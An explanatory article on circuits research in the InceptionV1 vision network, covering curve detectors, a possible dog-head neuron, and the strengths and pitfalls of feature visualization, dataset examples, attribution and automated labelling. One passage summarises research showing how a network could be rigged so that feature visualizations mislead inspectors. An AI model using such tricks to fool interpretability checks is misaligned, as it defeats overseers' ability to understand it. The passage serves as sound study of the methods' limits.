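# Finding and verifying circuits in vision models: curve detectors and pose-invariant dog-head detectors

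## What are neurons, features and circuits in a vision network?

In a neural network, a circuit is a small set of internal detectors together with the learned connections that build some of them out of others. Between 2018 and 2021, a group at the AI company OpenAI traced circuits by hand in InceptionV1, a network that names the main object in a photograph. One of the simpler detectors they described, a curve detector, responds to a curved line at one particular angle. A more elaborate one responds to dogs' heads whichever way the dog is facing, which makes it *pose-invariant*. Nobody designed these detectors; they formed as the network was trained to name objects. Researchers have argued since about whether they really detect what they seem to detect.

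### Convolution, ReLU and the receptive field

A vision network receives a picture as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Most of its layers are *convolutional*. A convolutional layer has small grids of weights, which are numbers learned during training. It slides each grid over its input, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products.

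For example, a small patch of a black-and-white picture could have three rows of five pixels, each with the values 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, so that the patch is dark on the left and bright on the right. The detector's weights could form a 3x3 grid with −1, 0, 1 in every row, and its *bias*, a constant added to every sum, could be −5. The grid fits over the patch in three positions.

| Columns under the grid | Pixels in each row | Weighted sum | With the bias | After ReLU |
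| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 0, 0, 10 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 to 5 | 0, 10, 10 | 30 | 25 | 25 |

The last column shows the values after the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative value with zero and leaves positive values alone. This toy detector fires for an edge that runs from dark to bright. Flipping the picture left to right changes the three values with the bias to −35, −35 and −5, and the ReLU turns all of them into zero. The value before the ReLU therefore contains information that the output lacks, because it differs between an edge that runs from bright to dark (−35) and a blank patch (−5).

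For this reason, researchers often plot a neuron's values before the ReLU. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that one curve detector in InceptionV1 has an average value of about −200 before the ReLU across the dataset, and is above zero in just 11% of cases. The value before the ReLU is also useful because it is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so researchers can split it exactly into the contributions of each earlier neuron.

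A real layer has many input grids and many output grids. Each output grid is a *channel*, and in this literature a *neuron* or *unit* means one whole channel: a single detector that the layer applies at every position of the image. Write $h_c$ for the output of earlier neuron $c$, $w_c$ for the weight grid that links it to the new neuron, and $b$ for the bias. The new neuron's value before the ReLU, $a$, and its output, $h$, are then

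$$a(x,y) = b + \sum_c \sum_{i,j} w_c(i,j)\,h_c(x+i,\,y+j), \qquad h(x,y) = \max(0,\,a(x,y)).$$

Circuits are built from the grids $w_c$. All the weights between two layers form a four-dimensional array, which is too complex to view directly. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that fixing one earlier neuron and one later neuron leaves a two-dimensional grid, which can be shown as a picture. When the earlier neuron fires at a given relative position, it excites the later neuron if the grid cell for that position is positive and inhibits it if the cell is negative.

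The *receptive field* of a neuron is the region of the input image that can affect its value at one position. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width from two numbers per layer, the width $k_l$ of the sliding window and the stride $s_l$, which is the number of positions the window moves at each step:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

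Each layer widens a neuron's receptive field, and a layer that comes after large strides widens it more. Pixels near the centre of the field have more paths to the neuron than pixels at the edge, so they influence it more. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve and covers only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

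### InceptionV1

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network as GoogLeNet, which won that year's ImageNet classification contest. The task was to sort photographs into 1,000 classes after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Some classes are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, so detectors for the details of dogs are useful for the task. The winning entry combined predictions from seven networks and 144 crops of each image, and its top five predictions omitted the correct label for 6.67% of images. The error rate for one network with one crop was 10.07%.

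The first three convolutional layers are conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. Nine larger blocks follow: mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b. Most writers drop the "mixed". A neuron's name combines its layer and channel number, so 3b:379, the curve detector whose average is −200, is channel 379 of mixed3b. The number of channels grows from 64 in conv2d0 to 480 in 3b and 1,024 in 5b, while the grid of positions shrinks from 112 by 112 to 7 by 7. Researchers call the first five layers, up to 3b, *early vision*. These layers contain 1,056 neurons by Szegedy and colleagues' channel counts.

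Distill, the online journal that published the OpenAI group's work as a series of short articles, reports around 10,000 neurons in the whole network. The outputs of the layers named above add up to only about 5,800, so the larger figure must include channels elsewhere, such as those inside the blocks.

Each block has four parallel branches that read the same input. The first is a 1x1 convolution, which mixes channels at each position separately. The second applies a 1x1 convolution and then a 3x3 one, and the third applies a 1x1 and then a 5x5. The fourth takes the maximum over each 3x3 patch and then applies a 1x1 convolution. The block stacks the four results into one layer. In 3b, the branches supply 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels, respectively.

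Related detectors tend to be in the same branch. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found 30 curve-related features in 3b, all in the 5x5 branch, which has a fifth of the layer's neurons. They put the odds of this happening by chance below 1 in 10²⁰. The branch has the layer's largest weight grids, which might explain why the curve features are there, but they note that the 5x5 branch of 3a has grids of the same size and specialises in colour, with no curve features. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports examples of similar grouping in 4a to 4e.

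With Szegedy and colleagues' window sizes and strides, the receptive field formula gives 7 pixels for conv2d0 and 19 for conv2d2. Along the 5x5 branches, it gives 59 for 3a and 91 for 3b. By 4b it reaches 235 pixels, more than the 224-pixel width of the input. So a curve detector in 3b receives input from a patch of the picture at most 91 pixels wide, while a neuron in 4b can in principle draw on nearly the whole picture. With a receptive field that wide, many other things in the picture might be activating a unit that appears to detect dogs' heads.

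### Reading two convolutions as one

The 1x1 convolution before the 5x5 one saves computation. In 3b it reduces 256 input channels to 32, a *bottleneck*. A direct 5x5 convolution from 256 channels to 96 would need about 614,000 weights, while the two-step version needs about 85,000.

The saving makes life harder for anyone reading the weights. No single grid now links a neuron in 3a to a curve detector in 3b, and the 32 channels in between are hard to interpret, since each has to carry a mixture of many signals. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, get round this by multiplying the two sets of weights together. If earlier neuron $c$ feeds bottleneck channel $m$ with weight $u_{m,c}$, and that channel feeds the later neuron through the grid $v_m$, the combined grid is

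$$W_c(i,j) = \sum_m v_m(i,j)\,u_{m,c}.$$

The result is a single 5x5 grid for each pair of neurons, as if the bottleneck were not there. In this literature, pictures of "the weights" between two neurons usually show these multiplied-out grids.

Multiplying out the weights ignores the bottleneck's own ReLU, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an earlier neuron feeds two bottleneck channels with weights 2 and −1, and these feed the later neuron, at some cell of the grid, with weights 3 and 4. The multiplied-out weight is 2·3 + (−1)·4 = 2. If the earlier neuron fires with strength 1, everything else is silent, and we leave out the biases, the first channel takes the value 2. The second would be −1, but the ReLU sets it to zero, so the later neuron receives 2·3 = 6 instead of 2. The multiplied-out weight is exact only for changes that leave both channels above zero.

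In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues extend the method across whole layers and give an example where it fails. The neuron 3b:345 detects object boundaries, partly from places where fine texture meets a smooth surface, and it responds whichever side the texture is on. Separate sets of neurons in 3a excite it for texture on the left and texture on the right. Multiplying out the weights two layers back cancels these two effects, so the texture detectors there appear to have no influence on the neuron. A multiplied-out grid is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about what a connection does, to be tested on the running network.

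### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues opened the series in Distill with an essay in March 2020. It sets out three claims under the heading "speculative". Their precedent was the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. The first two survive in modern biology, but the third, on how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even at that risk, and they offered their own both as statements of fact and as advice on what to study.

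The first claim in *Zoom In* is that *features* are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. A feature is a single number computed from the input. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, $\sum_i v_i h_i$, and the simplest direction is a single neuron. *Zoom In* mostly studies single neurons, but it uses the wider definition because some neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Later work by Gorton (2024) gives some support to that choice. It applied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned features, to the early layers and found that at least some previously uninterpretable neurons help represent interpretable features.

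The essay next claims that weights connect features into *circuits*, which can also be studied rigorously. It defines a circuit as a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weighted connections between them in the original network. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights, so editing the weights can show that an explanation is wrong. Olah and colleagues accept that a precise statement about a dozen neurons covers very little of what the network does. They hope that statements about the whole network can eventually be broken down into statements about circuits.

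The third claim, *universality*, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. "Zoom In" describes its evidence for this as anecdotal. It also says that circuits research could continue if the claim were false, but researchers would have to focus on a handful of important networks instead of building a general catalogue.

### The dispute over meaningful neurons

The second claim depends on the first, because a weight between two neurons can be interpreted only by someone who knows what both neurons detect. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared the network to a computer program whose variables have lost their names. At the time, researchers disagreed about whether neurons detect anything a person could name.

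One body of work reported neurons, or combinations of neurons, that seemed to track meaningful properties. Olah and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues, who in 2014 described object detectors that emerge in networks trained to recognise scenes. Some of the sceptical papers they cite suggest that networks rely mainly on texture, on local structure or on patterns too faint for people to notice; Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. Other objections are that meaningful features exist but matter less than the uninterpretable ones, and that researchers have misread the neurons they thought they understood. Leavitt and Morcos (2021) later treated it as an open question whether a network needs neurons that respond selectively to particular classes, and set out to test it in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*.

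According to Olah and colleagues, part of the trouble was that people had no settled vocabulary for distinguishing an object detector from a detector for a texture that tends to appear with the object. In his talk, Olah used neuron 4b:409 to show how hard the distinction is to draw. Photographs that excite the neuron contain dogs' heads, but they would also contain dogs' heads if it detected snouts and had a large receptive field, or if it detected a kind of fur that grows only on heads. He observed that machine learning had no tradition of evaluating such claims, so the disagreement was no surprise.

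Almost everyone accepts that vision networks contain edge detectors, but many doubt that they contain detectors for ears, cars or faces. Curve detectors made a good test case because they fall between these two groups, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw artificially, and the neurons studied are only a few layers from the pixels.

Olah said the group understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. If that 80% is a share of neurons, the group understood about 850 of the 1,056 early-vision neurons and about 2,150, or roughly a quarter, of the 9,000 or so later ones. He added that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial network, and that some models, such as those trained to play Atari games, seemed largely to lack features of this kind.

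"Quite well" was the group's own assessment, and the depth of study behind it must have varied. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors in 3b, but *Curve Detectors* took them months.

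## How does a researcher work out what a neuron detects, and how can each method mislead?

A researcher can often guess what a neuron detects by glancing at a few pictures. Checking the guess takes far longer, because each method can mislead in its own way. Olah and colleagues therefore combine several methods. They give seven arguments that the curve detectors in layer 3b really detect curves, and recommend the same seven for testing other neurons.

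| Argument | What the researcher does | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Feature visualization | Optimises an image to excite the neuron and checks that a curve appears | Causal |
| 2. Dataset examples | Looks at real images that excite the neuron strongly or moderately | Correlational |
| 3. Synthetic examples | Draws curves with chosen angles, curvatures and backgrounds, and measures the response | Causal |
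| 4. Joint tuning | Rotates images that excite the neuron and checks that the next curve detector takes over as it stops firing | Causal for the angle, correlational for everything else in the image |
| 5. Feature implementation | Reads the weights into the neuron and looks for a way of detecting curves | Weights |
| 6. Feature use | Checks that the later neurons it feeds detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals | Weights |
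| 7. Handwritten circuits | Sets the weights by hand, following the explanation, and compares the result with the original | Weights |

Olah and colleagues say that feature visualization establishes a causal link, and they class the last three arguments as based on circuits. The other entries in the right-hand column depend on whether the researcher changes the image or only observes which images excite the neuron. Olah and colleagues conclude from all seven arguments that curves cause these neurons to fire and that each neuron prefers a different angle. They do not claim to have ruled out other causes, but they conclude that any others must be rare or have a weaker effect.

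### Synthesising an image that excites the neuron

Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, produces an image that excites a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the version that the circuits work relies on. The researcher first chooses an objective, which is the number to maximise. It can be the neuron's output at one position, the output of a whole channel or the activity of an entire layer. Most of their images use the channel objective, which averages the output $h$ over all $N$ positions of the image $I$:

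$$J(I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} h(x,y;\,I), \qquad I_{t+1} = I_t + \eta\,\nabla_I J(I_t).$$

The second formula is *gradient ascent*. The image starts as random noise. For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_I J$ measures how much the objective would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that raises the objective, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The network's weights stay fixed.

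The toy edge detector from the previous section, with weights −1, 0, 1 in every row and a bias of −5, makes a simple example. Suppose the starting image is a 3x3 patch of grey with every pixel at 5. The weighted sum is 0, so the value before the ReLU is −5. The gradient of that value for each pixel is just the pixel's weight. A step of size 1 therefore darkens the left column by 1, brightens the right column by 1 and leaves the middle column alone. After five steps, every row is 0, 5, 10 and the value has risen to 25. The procedure has drawn an edge that runs from dark to bright. (Starting from the output after the ReLU would have failed, because the output is zero for the grey patch and for every patch close to it, so the gradient is zero too.)

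This method is limited because the picture it produces is only one of many that excite the detector equally. In the example, the middle column is grey only because the patch started out grey. Rows of 0, 0, 10 or 0, 10, 10 would also give 25.

Feature visualization arguably gives causal evidence, because the procedure adds to the image only what raises the neuron's activation. But in photographs, dogs' snouts come with eyes and fur, so a researcher cannot tell which of them matters. This was a problem for 4b:409, the possible dog-head detector. Olah reports that its feature visualization shows a snout, eyes and fur in a consistent arrangement, which suggests that the neuron detects a dog's head.

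In a deep network, however, plain gradient ascent produces an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns. The neuron responds strongly to them, although nothing similar occurs in photographs. Part of the cause seems to be layers that move their window several positions at a time, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Researchers suppress the noise with *regularisation*, which means extra constraints that favour natural-looking images. *Feature Visualization* distinguishes three families:

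- Frequency penalties punish differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They discourage real edges along with the noise.
- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can build up.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that resemble real data, usually with the help of a second network that has learned what photographs look like. The results are the most realistic, but it can be unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the prior.

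An image optimized to activate a neuron may have little to do with how the neuron behaves on photographs if the constraints on the image are weak, but strong constraints reintroduce the accidental correlations found in real photographs.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly relied on random transformations, including rotations of up to 5 degrees and shifts of up to 16 pixels, over 2,560 steps. They also optimised the strengths of the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the image, instead of its pixels. In principle, this changes how the optimisation searches but not which image is best. But the optimisation stops before it converges, so they could not tell whether the change also acts as a constraint.

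The constraints weaken the causal argument, because the final image depends on both what raises the activation and what the constraints allow. For example, a visualization made with random 5-degree rotations is a poor guide to how precisely a curve detector is tuned to its angle.

Another problem is that a single run shows one image, while a neuron may respond to several kinds of thing. *Feature Visualization* deals with this by optimising several images together and adding a *diversity term* that pushes them apart. For each image $I_a$, the method builds a table $G^{(a)}$, called a Gram matrix, that records how strongly each pair of channels $i$ and $j$ in a layer fires at the same positions:

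$$G^{(a)}_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} h_i(x,y;\,I_a)\,h_j(x,y;\,I_a), \qquad C = -\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\operatorname{vec}(G^{(a)})\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G^{(b)})}{\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G^{(a)})\rVert\,\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G^{(b)})\rVert}.$$

"vec" turns the table into one long list of numbers. The fraction equals 1 when two images have the same mixture of patterns, wherever they appear, and falls as the mixtures become less alike. Maximising $C$ together with the usual objective gives a set of images that all excite the neuron but differ from one another.

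Neuron 4a:143 shows why a diverse set of visualizations is useful. Its single visualization looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and edges that curve downwards. The diverse set includes images without eyes and one with edges that curve upwards, which suggests that the neuron mainly detects fur. Photographs broadly support this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resemble dog fur. But the pressure to make the images differ can also add unrelated details, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give eyes as an example. An eye in one image of a diverse set is therefore weak evidence that the neuron detects eyes.

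### Looking at real images

To collect dataset examples, a researcher runs the network over many photographs, records the neuron's activation on each and looks at the images in order of activation. This shows what the neuron responds to in practice, and it can reveal a second kind of stimulus that optimisation missed. However, it cannot separate what causes the neuron to activate from something that usually accompanies that cause. It can also find only stimuli that are in the dataset. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that natural images may not fully represent what a neuron responds to, and that the top images may not form a coherent summary.

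A neuron could respond strongly to curves and weakly to something else, and neither the images that activate it most nor a feature visualization would reveal the weak response. The OpenAI group therefore sampled images at random from every level of activation, including levels where the neuron outputs zero and only its value before the ReLU shows how close it came to firing.

Weak responses are usually far more common than strong ones, so the researcher also has to decide how much they matter. Counting images treats a barely active neuron like a very active one. The group's alternative was to weight each level of output $h$ by its size as well as its frequency $p(h)$. The share of the neuron's average output that comes from a band of levels $B$ is then

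$$\text{share}(B) = \frac{\sum_{h\in B} h\,p(h)}{\sum_h h\,p(h)}.$$

Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on 9% of image patches, 20 on another 1% and zero on the rest. Weak responses are nine times as common, but the strong ones contribute 0.20 of the average output of 0.29, or 69%. The measure assumes a response twice as strong matters twice as much to later layers, which is only roughly true. Some of InceptionV1's branches pass on only the largest value in each patch, which makes strong responses matter even more.

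### What people learn from the two kinds of picture

Researchers have used feature visualization since 2009, but for a long time nobody seems to have measured how well it helps people predict what neurons will do. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. In each trial of the main experiment, participants saw pictures that strongly excited one channel alongside pictures that excited it least. These reference pictures were either synthetic images made by the method of *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would excite the channel. One came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

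The ten participants chose correctly on 82% of trials with synthesised pictures and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored close to that without any reference pictures. In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72% with synthesised pictures and 91% with photographs when they saw nine pictures from each end of the range. Experts did no better than lay people. Accuracy did not differ significantly between channels hand-picked for being easy to interpret and channels drawn at random, which counts against the suspicion that published visualizations are unrepresentative.

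Borowski and colleagues included photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that the photographs worked so well. To the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs, they reply that the purpose is to explain how neurons respond to natural images.

I think a more serious problem with the task is that someone who mistakes 4b:409 for a fur detector would still pick the photograph with a dog in it. People can choose correctly by spotting anything that accompanies the cause of the neuron's activation. The task therefore doesn't test the claimed advantage of feature visualization, which is that it separates the cause from what merely accompanies it.

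After comments from reviewers and audiences, the same group tested whether people could predict how changing an image affects a channel's activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a channel and covered part of each with a square 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the channel more. The study had 323 crowdworkers, with 50 people in each of five conditions.

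| Reference pictures | Correct choices |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60% |
| Synthesised | 68% |
| Photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthesised pictures | 66% to 67% |

Synthesised pictures helped, but no more than the alternatives did. Someone with no reference pictures would score 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object stayed visible. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1% to 6% better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

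The result has limited relevance to curve detectors. The study sampled channels from the 3x3 and pooling branches, while all the curve detectors in 3b are in the 5x5 branch. A 90-pixel square would also hide almost the whole 91-pixel receptive field of a neuron in 3b, so a test using one could not show whether people can tell a curve detector from a line detector.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the earlier task of choosing between two photographs, collecting more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. Photographs helped more than synthesised pictures for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. For two networks, they made the task harder by taking the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top.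 Scores with synthesised pictures fell close to chance, and scores with photographs also dropped sharply.

The results of this harder test weaken the case for relying on extreme examples of either kind, but not the case for sampling the whole range, because the reference pictures still came from the extremes.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that feature visualizations can mislead. A network's designer could even cause this on purpose. Synthesised images look unlike photographs, so the designer could add neurons that tell the two apart, and wire another neuron to respond to dogs in photographs but to flowers in synthesised images. Gradient ascent on that neuron would produce images of flowers, while the network still classified photographs as before. There is no reason to think that anyone tampered with InceptionV1 like this, but the noise that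 plain gradient ascent produces shows that even ordinary neurons can respond strongly to patterns that photographs do not contain.

*Feature Visualization* had warned before these criticisms that the method would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself. Olah and colleagues combine it with dataset examples, and they consider it a strong argument when the two agree. The mixed condition of the 2021 study showed no benefit from the combination, but its participants typically spent 4 to 9 seconds on a trial.

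Olah and colleagues also distinguish whether a method is useful to people from whether a particular statement about a network is true. The human studies address the first question. They are good evidence against treating a synthesised picture as an explanation by itself, but they don't show whether a given neuron detects curves, which other methods can test.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, agree that current visualization methods often produce unrecognisable images with repetitive patterns. To fix this, they propose matching the statistical distribution of real data, and they report more understandable images, including for modern architectures. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* extends activation maximization to intermediate layers of both convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design for which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found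 no generally accepted method.

### Splitting a response into contributions

Dataset examples leave open which part of an image excited the neuron. Many of the photographs that most excite 3b:379 show clocks, for instance, so it could be a clock detector. *Attribution* splits the value before the ReLU into contributions from earlier neurons. The contribution of earlier neuron $c$ at each cell of its weight grid is its activation times the weight:

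$$A_c(i,j) = w_c(i,j)\,h_c(x+i,\,y+j), \qquad a(x,y) = b + \sum_c\sum_{i,j}A_c(i,j).$$

A list of several thousand contributions is hard to read, so the OpenAI group used feature visualization to synthesise an image that excites the earlier neurons in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. Because it uses absolute size, the image shows both what excited the neuron and what inhibited it. It also has the weaknesses of feature visualization.

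Attribution can mislead even when the contributions add up exactly to the neuron's value, because an input that contributes zero can still affect that value. For an input with rows of 0, 0, 10, the toy edge detector's value is 25: the right column contributes 30, the bias contributes −5, and the dark left column contributes nothing. Brightening the left column to 10 would lower the value to −5.

For the curve detectors in 3b, the sum is exact only for the 32 bottleneck channels that feed them directly. Tracing the sum back to 3a requires the multiplied-out grids, which are approximate.

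### Drawing and rotating stimuli

Photographs of curves aren't labeled with angle and radius, so researchers who want to vary one property at a time can draw the images themselves, a standard technique in visual neuroscience. Any difference in the neuron's response must then come from the property they changed. For a dog-head detector, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a 3D model of a head from different angles.

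Testing a neuron on drawings covers only the shapes that someone thinks to draw. If they are all curves, a neuron that detects any smooth boundary would look like a curve detector. The set therefore also needs to include similar shapes that aren't curves, such as straight lines and sharp corners. Drawings also lack most of the detail of photographs, so a neuron may respond to them differently.

A *tuning curve* plots the response against the property that the researcher varies. For the joint tuning argument, the researcher collects a set $D$ of photographs that excite one curve detector, rotates each by an angle $\theta$ and records the response of every neuron $n$ in the family. With $R_\theta$ for the rotation, the average response is

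$$T_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{I\in D} h_n(R_\theta I).$$

A peak in one neuron's tuning curve is weak evidence of what the neuron detects. Rotating a photograph turns everything in it, so a detector for upright cups would also stop firing as the picture turned. A more informative result is a second neuron starting to fire as the first stops, then a third, and so on around the circle. This suggests that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same feature, though it doesn't identify the feature. Olah and colleagues credit Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 on tuning curves and the importance of neuron families.

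### Labelling images and testing the labels

A researcher who believes a neuron detects curves may see curves in every image that activates it. To guard against this, the OpenAI group sampled images from each range of activation levels, hid the activations, sorted the images by hand and only then compared the labels with the neuron's responses. Agreement shows that the neuron tracks something a person can recognise, but not that this feature causes the response.

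The labels can also be wrong. After looking at hundreds of curves, the group's labeller found he could no longer tell faint ones from illusions.

Sampling equally from every band can also mislead, because it over-represents rare responses. Suppose that strong responses make up 1% of a neuron's responses and weak ones make up the rest, and that curves appear in 90% of the images in the strong band but only 10% of those in the weak band. Half of the labelled images would show curves, but only about 11% of all the images that make the neuron fire would (0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 10%).

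Other researchers have automated both the labelling and the check. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, work mainly on the second-to-last layer of a network, in three stages:

1. *Select.* They keep neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is well above their median, which suggests a clear preference, and collect the 20 images that excite each neuron most.
2. *Hypothesize.* They crop each image to its most active region and group similar crops. A model that compares images with text then picks the two best-matching labels for each group from a fixed list.
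3. *Verify.* They give each label to an image generator and measure how often the new pictures excite the neuron.

Their score for a label, the *activation rate*, is the share of generated images $x$ that push the neuron's activation $a(x)$ above a threshold $T$, which only the top 1% of the original images exceed:

$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{gen}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{gen}}}\mathbf{1}\{a(x)>T\}.$$

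Their main example is neuron 162 of ResNet-18, a later image classifier. Two labels looked plausible from the top images, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures generated from the first label passed the threshold 26% of the time, and those from the second passed 98% of the time. Even the rejected label did far better than 1%, perhaps because pictures of beards also contain curly hair.

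On ResNet-50, a larger classifier, Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86%, against 58% for the best earlier method. The comparison favors their method because they discard labels that score below the initial average and then recompute the average. Without the verification stage, their method scores 73%, which cuts its lead over the best earlier method by about half.

The method also depends on which images the generator can produce. The average fell to 75% for a network trained on satellite images, which look very different from the generated ones. A high rate shows that pictures matching the label are enough to excite the neuron, but the neuron may respond just as strongly to other things. The generator also adds correlations, since a picture of a curly coat will probably have a dog in it.

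### Reading the weights

The methods so far use only a neuron's input and output. A researcher can also study how the network builds the neuron by reading the weights *into* it, which means finding the earlier neurons with the largest weights and checking where in the grid of weights they excite or inhibit it. If an earlier neuron detects short curves and its positive weights are arranged along a curve, the later neuron detects short curves that join into a longer one. The researcher can also read the weights *out of* the neuron to check which later neurons use it and whether a curve would be useful to them.

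Reading the weights can reveal a second cause of firing that is too rare to appear among the sampled images, because that cause would still have to act through the weights. Olah and colleagues found no sign of one in the curve detectors, but they did not understand many of the smaller weights. Small weights can add up, since a hundred earlier neurons with weights of 0.05 would together outweigh a single neuron with a weight of 1 if they all fired equally strongly at once. A large weight also has little effect if the earlier neuron hardly ever fires. The weights do not show how often either happens, so the researcher still has to check activations on real images.

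Olah and colleagues argue that weights become more useful for neurons in later layers, because drawing stimuli for something as complex as a dog's head takes a lot of work. But they understood only about a quarter of the neurons beyond early vision, so they could not interpret most of the weights between them.

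## Do curve detectors really detect curves?

Ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1 fire strongly at pictures of curves, each at its own angle. That much is easy to show. But "this neuron detects curves" can mean several things, and some are much harder to establish than others. *Curve Detectors* makes four claims:

- Causality: curves themselves make the neurons fire, not something that tends to appear alongside curves.
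- Generality: the neurons respond to many kinds of curve, across a wide range of radii and largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture.
- Purity: the neurons have no meaningful second function.
- Family: between them, the ten neurons cover curves at every angle.

The evidence for all four comes mainly from showing the neurons images and recording their responses. How the network builds these neurons from edges and simpler curves is a separate question.

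The curves are fairly gentle arcs. Olah and colleagues put the radius at around 60 pixels, so roughly a quarter of the circle fits inside a neuron's 91-pixel receptive field. Their definition of curve detectors excludes neurons that respond to whole circles, spirals, S-shapes, straight lines or sharp corners.

### How 3b:379 responds to photographs

Some of the experiments took a lot of manual work, so Cammarata and colleagues did them on one neuron, 3b:379, and expected the main ideas to apply to the other nine. This neuron's activation averages about −200 before the ReLU, and it fires in only 11% of cases. Above zero, the distribution has an exponential tail, so each fixed increase in activation divides the probability by the same factor. Images sampled at random from different activation levels look quite different.

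| Value before the ReLU | Typical images |
| --- | --- |
| Strongly positive | Curves that look like the neuron's feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, which are too flat, slightly off the preferred angle or flawed in some other way |
| Near zero | Straight lines and images without arcs, plus some curves about 45° off the preferred angle |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° off the preferred angle |

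In the bottom row, a curve at the wrong angle lowers the neuron's value further than an image with no curve does. We wouldn't expect this if the neuron responded to curved objects in general, or to a texture they often have.

### Causality

Photographs cannot show whether 3b:379 responds to clocks or to the curves of their rims, so Cammarata and colleagues rely mainly on feature visualization and attribution to support their claim that curves cause the neurons to fire. Every image they optimised to excite a curve neuron contained a curve, even when they added a diversity term to make the images differ from one another. The attribution images for photographs also showed curves.

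Their drawings are arguably better evidence, because a simple drawing of a curve contains no clock face and does not depend on an optimiser's constraints. The group wrote a program that draws curves with any chosen angle and curvature, an approach borrowed from experiments on curve-sensitive neurons in animals. The most effective drawings raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset, and they had about the same angle and curvature as the neuron's feature visualization.

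The standard deviation behind the figure of 24 comes from photographs, in which clear-cut curves are rare, so a clean drawn curve is an unusual input. More importantly, the response rises and falls as the experimenter turns or bends the curve, and nothing else in the picture could explain the change.

A neuron that fires for a drawn curve might also fire for any shape whose outline runs in the right direction. Curve neurons do respond partially to straight edges within a narrow band of angles, which makes some sense because a straight edge is a curve with infinite radius. To test this possibility, Cammarata and colleagues drew corners from pairs of straight lines and varied the corners' orientation and size. On a plot of the responses, the activations formed two streaks, each covering the orientations where one of the lines ran along the tangent of the neuron's preferred curve. The response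 was strongest where the streaks touched, at the corner that most resembled the curve.

They then drew a series of shapes that turned gradually from a corner into a smooth arc. The strongest response grew with every step towards the arc. The neuron seems to add up evidence from pieces of edge along the curve, so it responds partially to a corner with some of those pieces in the right places and fully to a complete arc.

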